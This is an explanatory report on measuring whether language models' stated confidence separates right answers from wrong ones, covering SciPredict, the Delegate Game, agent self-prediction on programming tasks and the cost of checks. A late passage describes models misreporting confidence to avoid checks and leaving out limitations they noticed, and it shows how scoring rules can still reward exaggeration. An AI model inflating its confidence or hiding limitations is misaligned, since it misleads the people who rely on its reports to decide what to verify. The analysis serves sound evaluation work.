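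On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on confidence. That result alone would have been misleading. The correctness-trained model was nearly certain of all its answers, which gave it a low error on CommonsenseQA because the questions were easy, but an error of 0.88 on SimpleQA.

Examiners can also change the difficulty within one subject. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of maths problems and found that accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. An even better test would ask the same question twice, once with the paragraph that contains the answer and once without it. The subject and wording would stay the same, so the model could lower its confidence appropriately only by detecting that it lacked the information.

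#### Mixed questions and repeated answers

Examiners could mix easy and hard questions that look alike, such as the birthdays of famous and obscure scientists, and calculate discrimination separately for each group. Mixing also prevents a model from inferring the difficulty from the exam as a whole. If discrimination is high over the mixture but close to 0.50 within each group, the model is distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

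An examiner can control for differences in difficulty between questions by collecting several replies to the same question and checking whether the right ones have higher confidence. A model that bases its confidence only on the question would fail this test. Damani and colleagues found that confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of the same solution. So confidence depends partly on the solution, although this doesn't show that better solutions got higher confidence.

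Repeated replies to the same question also make it possible to check a model's confidence without an answer key. If only one answer can be right, the confidences the model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. For Damani's model, they added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more on unfamiliar subjects, where the model could be confident in several contradictory answers.

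#### Comparing a model with other models

Even a model that passes these tests may be judging answers in general rather than its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. When the models were shown only the questions, they did about equally well. Moon's control experiment on OLMo 3 had a similar result.

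An examiner could therefore subtract the score that other models' results predict for each question and check whether the model's stated confidence predicts what remains. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies the same idea to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. It separates behaviour typical of language models from behaviour specific to one model, because only the latter requires self-knowledge to predict.

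None of these tests requires the model to observe its own internal activity. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can answer questions about what it knows without doing so. A reader who only wants to find wrong answers can ignore how the model produces its confidence, as long as the confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones when the questions change.

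## SciPredict and the choice of which AI work to check

Scientists would save a lot of time if they knew which of a model's predictions they could trust without running the experiment. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), tests how close models are to making this possible. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies tests and training data to AI developers. The exam asks models and human experts to predict the results of real experiments and to rate how far each prediction can be trusted.

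Experts wrote 405 questions about studies in physics, biology and chemistry that first appeared after 31 March 2025, so that the models wouldn't have seen the results in training. One question describes an experiment on two species of capuchin monkey and asks how they will compare in social tolerance and problem-solving. Another asks how many decibels a light modulator made of lithium niobate will drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 counts as correct. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% need an answer in words and 28% need a number. The set cost \$336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work.

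Fifteen models took the exam without web access. A separate group of experts answered questions in their own fields. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. The table shows the share of right answers that Sehwag and colleagues reported for each science.

| Test taker | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
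| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 19% | 22% | 21% |
| Human experts | 23% | 9% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 16% | 13% | 12% | 15% |

The models gained about 3 points on average when given background facts chosen by experts, and the full range of scores was 14% to 26%. These scores are low, since someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and left the rest blank would get 10% to 13% of the exam right.

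### Confidence in an answer and feasibility of a question

Besides rating difficulty, test takers gave two ratings from 1 to 5 that are easy to mix up, confidence and feasibility. Confidence is how sure they were that their own answer was right. Feasibility is whether they thought reasoning alone could predict the outcome, from 1 (impossible without the experiment) to 5 (very feasible). A chemist who thinks established theory settles a question but doubts that she has applied it correctly would give high feasibility and low confidence.

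The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged infeasible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they judged feasible. Their accuracy also rose with their confidence. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how confident they were or how feasible they thought the outcome was to predict.

Sehwag and colleagues call this a difference in calibration. In this report's terms, it is a difference in discrimination, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so it can't be too high or too low by a measurable amount.

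The experts can have given the top rating to at most a fifth of their answers, if they were right on 20% of all questions, 80% at the top rating and at least 5% at every other rating. On 405 questions, that is about 80 answers. If they gave the top rating much less often, the 80% is imprecise. With 20 answers, for example, chance would typically move it by 9 points either way.

The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts had judged feasible. A laboratory could therefore decide which of a model's predictions to trust by asking an expert about the question, without asking the model about its answer. This would take much less expert time than an experiment. The result also suggests that the questions contain clues to their predictability that the models' ratings miss. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

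### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is right, $L$ the cost of using a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a check. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. If a check always finds a mistake and supplies the right answer, checking costs $c$. It is therefore worth checking when

$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

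If a mistake costs 1,000 and a check costs 100, the reader should check every output with a confidence below 90%. Compared with checking, accepting a right output saves 100 and accepting a wrong one loses 900. An exam that deducts nine marks for a wrong answer has the same ratio of loss to gain, and so the same 90% threshold. Checks are worth less if they miss some mistakes, so if they find only 80% of them, the threshold falls to 87.5%.

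Suppose systems X and Y each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 850 are right. X states 95% confidence for 800 outputs, of which 760 are right, and 45% for the other 200, of which 90 are right. Y states 85% for every output. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only X's confidence helps distinguish the outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

With Y, the reader's best option is to check everything, which costs 100,000, since accepting everything would cost 150,000. With X, the reader accepts the 800 outputs marked 95%, loses 40,000 to the 40 mistakes among them, and spends 20,000 checking the rest. The total is 60,000, even though X makes as many mistakes as Y.

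How much the reader saves depends on the cost of a check. A mistake still costs 1,000 in every row of the table.

| Cost of a check | Check below | Total cost with X | Total cost with Y | Saved by discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 60,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 150 | 85% | 70,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 |
| 300 | 70% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 600 | 40% | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |

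The reader should check everything when checking takes very little effort, and nothing when it takes a great deal. X's confidences are useful only between these extremes, where they can change what the reader checks.

The rule also works only if $p$ is accurate. If X wrote 99% and 92% instead of 95% and 45%, the reader would accept everything and lose 150,000. By marking a sample of X's outputs, the reader would find that those labeled 92% are right only 45% of the time, and could then recover the savings.

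If a wrong prediction costs a laboratory 1,000 and an experiment costs 100, skipping the experiment makes sense only when the prediction is more than 90% likely to be right. Experts are right 80% of the time when they judge an outcome feasible to predict, so the laboratory should still run the experiment. It should rely on their predictions only if an experiment costs more than 200. For a model that is right 20% of the time however feasible it judges the prediction to be, the experiment would have to cost more than 800.

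### Error rate against coverage

Readers often can't say how much harm a mistake would do, but they may know the highest error rate they can tolerate. They can then accept outputs without checking them, starting with those with the highest confidence, and stop when the error rate among the accepted outputs reaches that limit. The share of outputs they accept this way is the *coverage*.

| Coverage | Errors among accepted outputs, X | Errors among accepted outputs, Y |
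|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 11% | 15% |
| 100% | 15% | 15% |

A reader who tolerates 5% errors can accept 800 of X's outputs and none of Y's. In SciPredict, the experts' error rate was about 80% across all their predictions, but it would fall to about 20% if someone accepted only those with the top feasibility rating. A model's error rate would stay near 80% no matter what share of its predictions someone accepted.

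The most accurate system isn't always the best one to use. Suppose system Z gets only 700 of 1,000 outputs right. It states 99% confidence for 500 outputs, of which 495 are right, and 41% for the other 500, of which 205 are right. If a missed mistake costs 1,000 and a check costs 100, a reader who checks only the 41% group loses 5,000 through mistakes and spends 50,000 on checks. The total of 55,000 is lower than X's 60,000, even though Z makes twice as many mistakes. But this assumes that the check supplies the right answer. If repairing each mistake found costs another 100, Z's total rises to 84,500 and X's to only 71,000, because the reader finds 295 mistakes in Z's work and 110 in X's.

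To set a confidence threshold, the reader needs a sample of outputs that someone has marked. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes methods that adjust the threshold until the chance of failure stays below a chosen level. These methods correct for multiple testing, because a reader who tries many thresholds on the same sample will find one that looks safe by luck. The paper also describes cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one.

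To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the outputs accepted at a single threshold are wrong, the reader must mark at least 59 of them and find no mistakes. For an error rate below 1%, the reader must mark at least 299 and find none.

### Good averages and unreliable subgroups

A group of outputs can be well calibrated on average and still contain a part that nobody should trust. Suppose a system states 92% confidence for each of 1,000 outputs, and 920 are right. The calibration error is zero, and with the usual costs the reader accepts everything and loses 80,000. But 800 of the outputs are routine, and 99% of these are right, while the other 200 concern unusual cases, and only 64% of these are right. A reader who knew this would accept the routine outputs, which include 8 mistakes, and check the unusual ones, for a total cost of 28,000.

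The Brier score can't reveal this problem by itself. Let $q_i$ be the real chance that output $i$ is right, and let everything in the group have the same stated confidence $p$, equal to the average of the $q_i$. The expected Brier score is then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - p)^2$$

The last term is the *grouping loss*. In the example, the Brier score of 0.0736 is the sum of 0.0196 of grouping loss and 0.0540 that would remain even if the system knew every $q_i$. Murphy's decomposition counts both as part of the outcome variance, so both look like unavoidable doubt.

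*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, ICLR 2026) presents ways to estimate the grouping loss and how much it harms decisions. The loss was substantial when language models answered questions, though smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The method also finds subgroups where a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Using it to decide which predictions to pass to a stronger model gave higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods.

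Anyone who searches for subgroups should test them on new data, because if you split 1,000 outputs by enough features, some small subgroup will have a high error rate by chance. A subgroup is also useful only if the reader can recognise it before knowing which outputs are right, which here means spotting an unusual case when it arrives.

### Whether models act on their confidence in the Delegate Game

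Users increasingly let models decide when to ask for help. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with the Delegate Game, which was inspired by experiments that let animals skip a task when they are unsure. For each question, a model either answers or hands the question to a teammate. The model has to maximise the team's number of correct answers, and it never states its confidence.

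Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on other questions from the same set. If the teammate is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 70% and delegate otherwise. Ackerman had already asked the model all the questions in an ordinary test, so he could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right.

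He tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on science questions and short factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. A model could do well just by delegating questions that look hard, so he removed the effect of topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty before calculating the correlation between being right in the ordinary test and choosing to answer in the game. Many models showed a real correlation, but few did on all four question sets. Newer models tended to do better, though the highest correlation in any test was 0.3.

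One reason is that the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. A fairer way to check whether the models use their confidence is to compare their decisions with the probabilities they gave the options in the ordinary test. The best correlation in that comparison was nearly 0.5.

The models still left a lot of their confidence unused, and Ackerman suggests several reasons. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had got everything right. OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in 15 of 16 tests, which he thinks may come from their later training. During the game, the models also changed their answers to nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer themselves, so their confidence may have changed too.

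Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, give a more favourable account of models' decisions. They let models choose whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too optimistic, so the decisions were still poor. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after seeing their earlier failures and then made much better decisions.

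The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Barkan and colleagues compared models' decisions with the success rates the models stated, while Ackerman compared decisions with earlier answers and with probabilities the models didn't have to state. A model may act sensibly on a probability it has stated but make little use of one it hasn't. Moon's tests make this explanation less certain, because most of the small models he tested applied a stated threshold badly even when he gave them the probability. Either way, a reader can't assume that a model is sure just because it doesn't express doubt.

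### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Checking its work can take hours, so a good prediction of success would be more useful for an agent's task than for a quiz.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such predictions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. For each task, one agent wrote the code and a second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the files but couldn't run anything. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it and after it ended. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

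The table gives average predictions and, in brackets, discrimination (0.50 is no better than chance). Some averages come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |
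| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |

Every average is far too high. Discrimination was also slightly worse after the work than before it, even though the reviewer could then see the finished code. The difference could be due to chance for each model, but it goes in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent recognized beforehand that the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a browser setting, and gave a 45% chance of success. After seeing neat code that guessed the name, it gave 82%, and the code failed.

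Claude's predictions became more cautious during the work, but this didn't help identify the tasks it would fail. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. At the halfway point, its calibration error was about half what it was after the work, but only because its falling estimates were passing near the true success rate. Its estimates fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 points on tasks it failed, so a manager who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped slightly more of the successful work than the unsuccessful work.

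Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on their multi-step tasks, where several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Most of the models they tested predicted success better than chance, but newer and larger models weren't generally better at it, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

Looking for bugs helped GPT-5.2-Codex by lowering its estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures. Rescaling the ordinary estimates does this better, and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but most of the rescaled estimates must then be fairly close to 35%, which makes them of little use to a manager deciding which code to check. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failures, which is what a reader needs, though with 100 tasks this could still be chance.

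Suppose a manager accepts all code with an estimate of at least 70%. Across the three models, the ordinary review would let through 72% of the failed attempts, while the search for bugs would let through 45%. The search cost \$0.52 per task, compared with \$0.23 for the ordinary review. The extra \$0.29 is worth spending if a bad patch causes hours of work, but the search doesn't replace a person's review.

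### Where confidence helps, adds little or misleads

Stated confidence is most useful when checking an answer takes a lot of time or money and everyone can agree afterwards whether the answer was right. Predicting the result of an experiment is a good example. Choosing the wrong conditions for growing a protein crystal can waste months, and the experiment eventually shows whether the prediction was right.

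An agent's confidence adds little when a machine can do the check. If a program has a good set of tests, running them takes almost no effort and gives better information than asking an agent whether they would pass. The first row of the cost table describes this case. Confidence can still help with what the tests don't cover, such as whether the program does what the customer wanted.

A system's stated confidence is riskier to rely on for unfamiliar work, because a reader learns what its 90% means from past outputs. A system that was right on 90% of routine contracts may also give 90% confidence on clauses from another country's law and be right only half the time. The reader can't tell this from the stated confidences, and may not notice that the work has changed.

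#### Work that is partly right

A single probability is hard to interpret when an output makes many claims. One SciPredict question asks how switching certain nerve connections on and off affects fear in mice, and the marking guide lists seven findings the answer should contain. Someone who is 90% sure of each finding, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 48% sure of getting all seven. Someone who reports 90% for the whole answer may be honest but have a different standard of correctness in mind.

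A reader can ask for a confidence in each claim, or in a precise statement such as "no number in this report is off by more than 5%". Neither helps much with an essay or a design whose quality is a matter of taste. Kaddour and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what good calibration would mean for creative work.

#### Errors that several systems share

Asking several systems is a useful check when their errors are independent. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally common, they are right 98% of the time when they all agree. But before the programming work began, the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. They agreed because they nearly always predicted success. When told to look for bugs, they agreed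 on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

Using a rival model as the judge didn't solve the problem either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave Gemini's code an average of 51% and its own 74%, but Gemini gave GPT's code 91% and its own 72%.

The outputs of one system can share errors, like exam answers that depend on one formula. If 800 outputs rely on the same formula, a reader who can't tolerate 800 mistakes at once should check the formula, even though each output is above the threshold.

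#### A system with a reason to misreport

The checking rule assumes that a system reports its best estimate. A system trained on whether people accept its work would learn to report 90% confidence whenever that is enough to avoid a check. Some models already leave out limitations they have noticed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests.

A proper scoring rule reduces this incentive but may not remove it. Suppose a developer checks a random tenth of the outputs and subtracts the squared error on those from the system's score, while each accepted output adds 0.01. If an output has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% adds an expected penalty of $0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.004$ and gains 0.01. Exaggerating to 90% would raise the system's expected score for every output with more than a 58% chance of being right.

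Random checks at least reveal the exaggeration, because a smaller share of the outputs marked 90% turn out to be right. A reader who checks only low-confidence work would never see this. With system X, checking 40 of the 800 accepted outputs would cost 4,000 and typically find two mistakes, or about eight if the group's accuracy had slipped from 95% to 80%.

### From questions with known answers to questions without them

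An examiner can measure self-knowledge only on questions with known answers, but readers need it on questions they can't answer themselves. SciPredict narrows this gap by using results that the examiner knows and the models have had no chance to read. Some of the gap remains because its experiments had clear, published results, while laboratories also plan experiments that turn out to be inconclusive or are never written up. Experts who judge feasibility well for published studies may do worse on those.

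When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for nearly every model. A researcher planning an experiment doesn't have four possible results to choose from, so confidence that matched accuracy on multiple-choice questions would be too high in the laboratory. Background facts chosen by experts made the models more accurate but hardly changed their confidence, so changing the available information can also cause a mismatch.

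A model's accuracy on one exam is only a rough guide to its accuracy on another. Across the fifteen models, the correlation between accuracy on SciPredict and on *Humanity's Last Exam* was about 0.46, so one explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy may not carry over between exams any better.

The best evidence about a model's reliability for a particular use therefore comes from testing it in that use. A laboratory could record a model's predictions and confidences for its next 200 experiments, run a random selection of them, and compare the results with what it recorded. Random selection matters because people might otherwise choose the experiments with the most doubtful or most promising outcomes. The comparison would serve as an exam on the laboratory's own questions, and the laboratory would have to repeat it whenever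 it changed the model or the kind of experiment.
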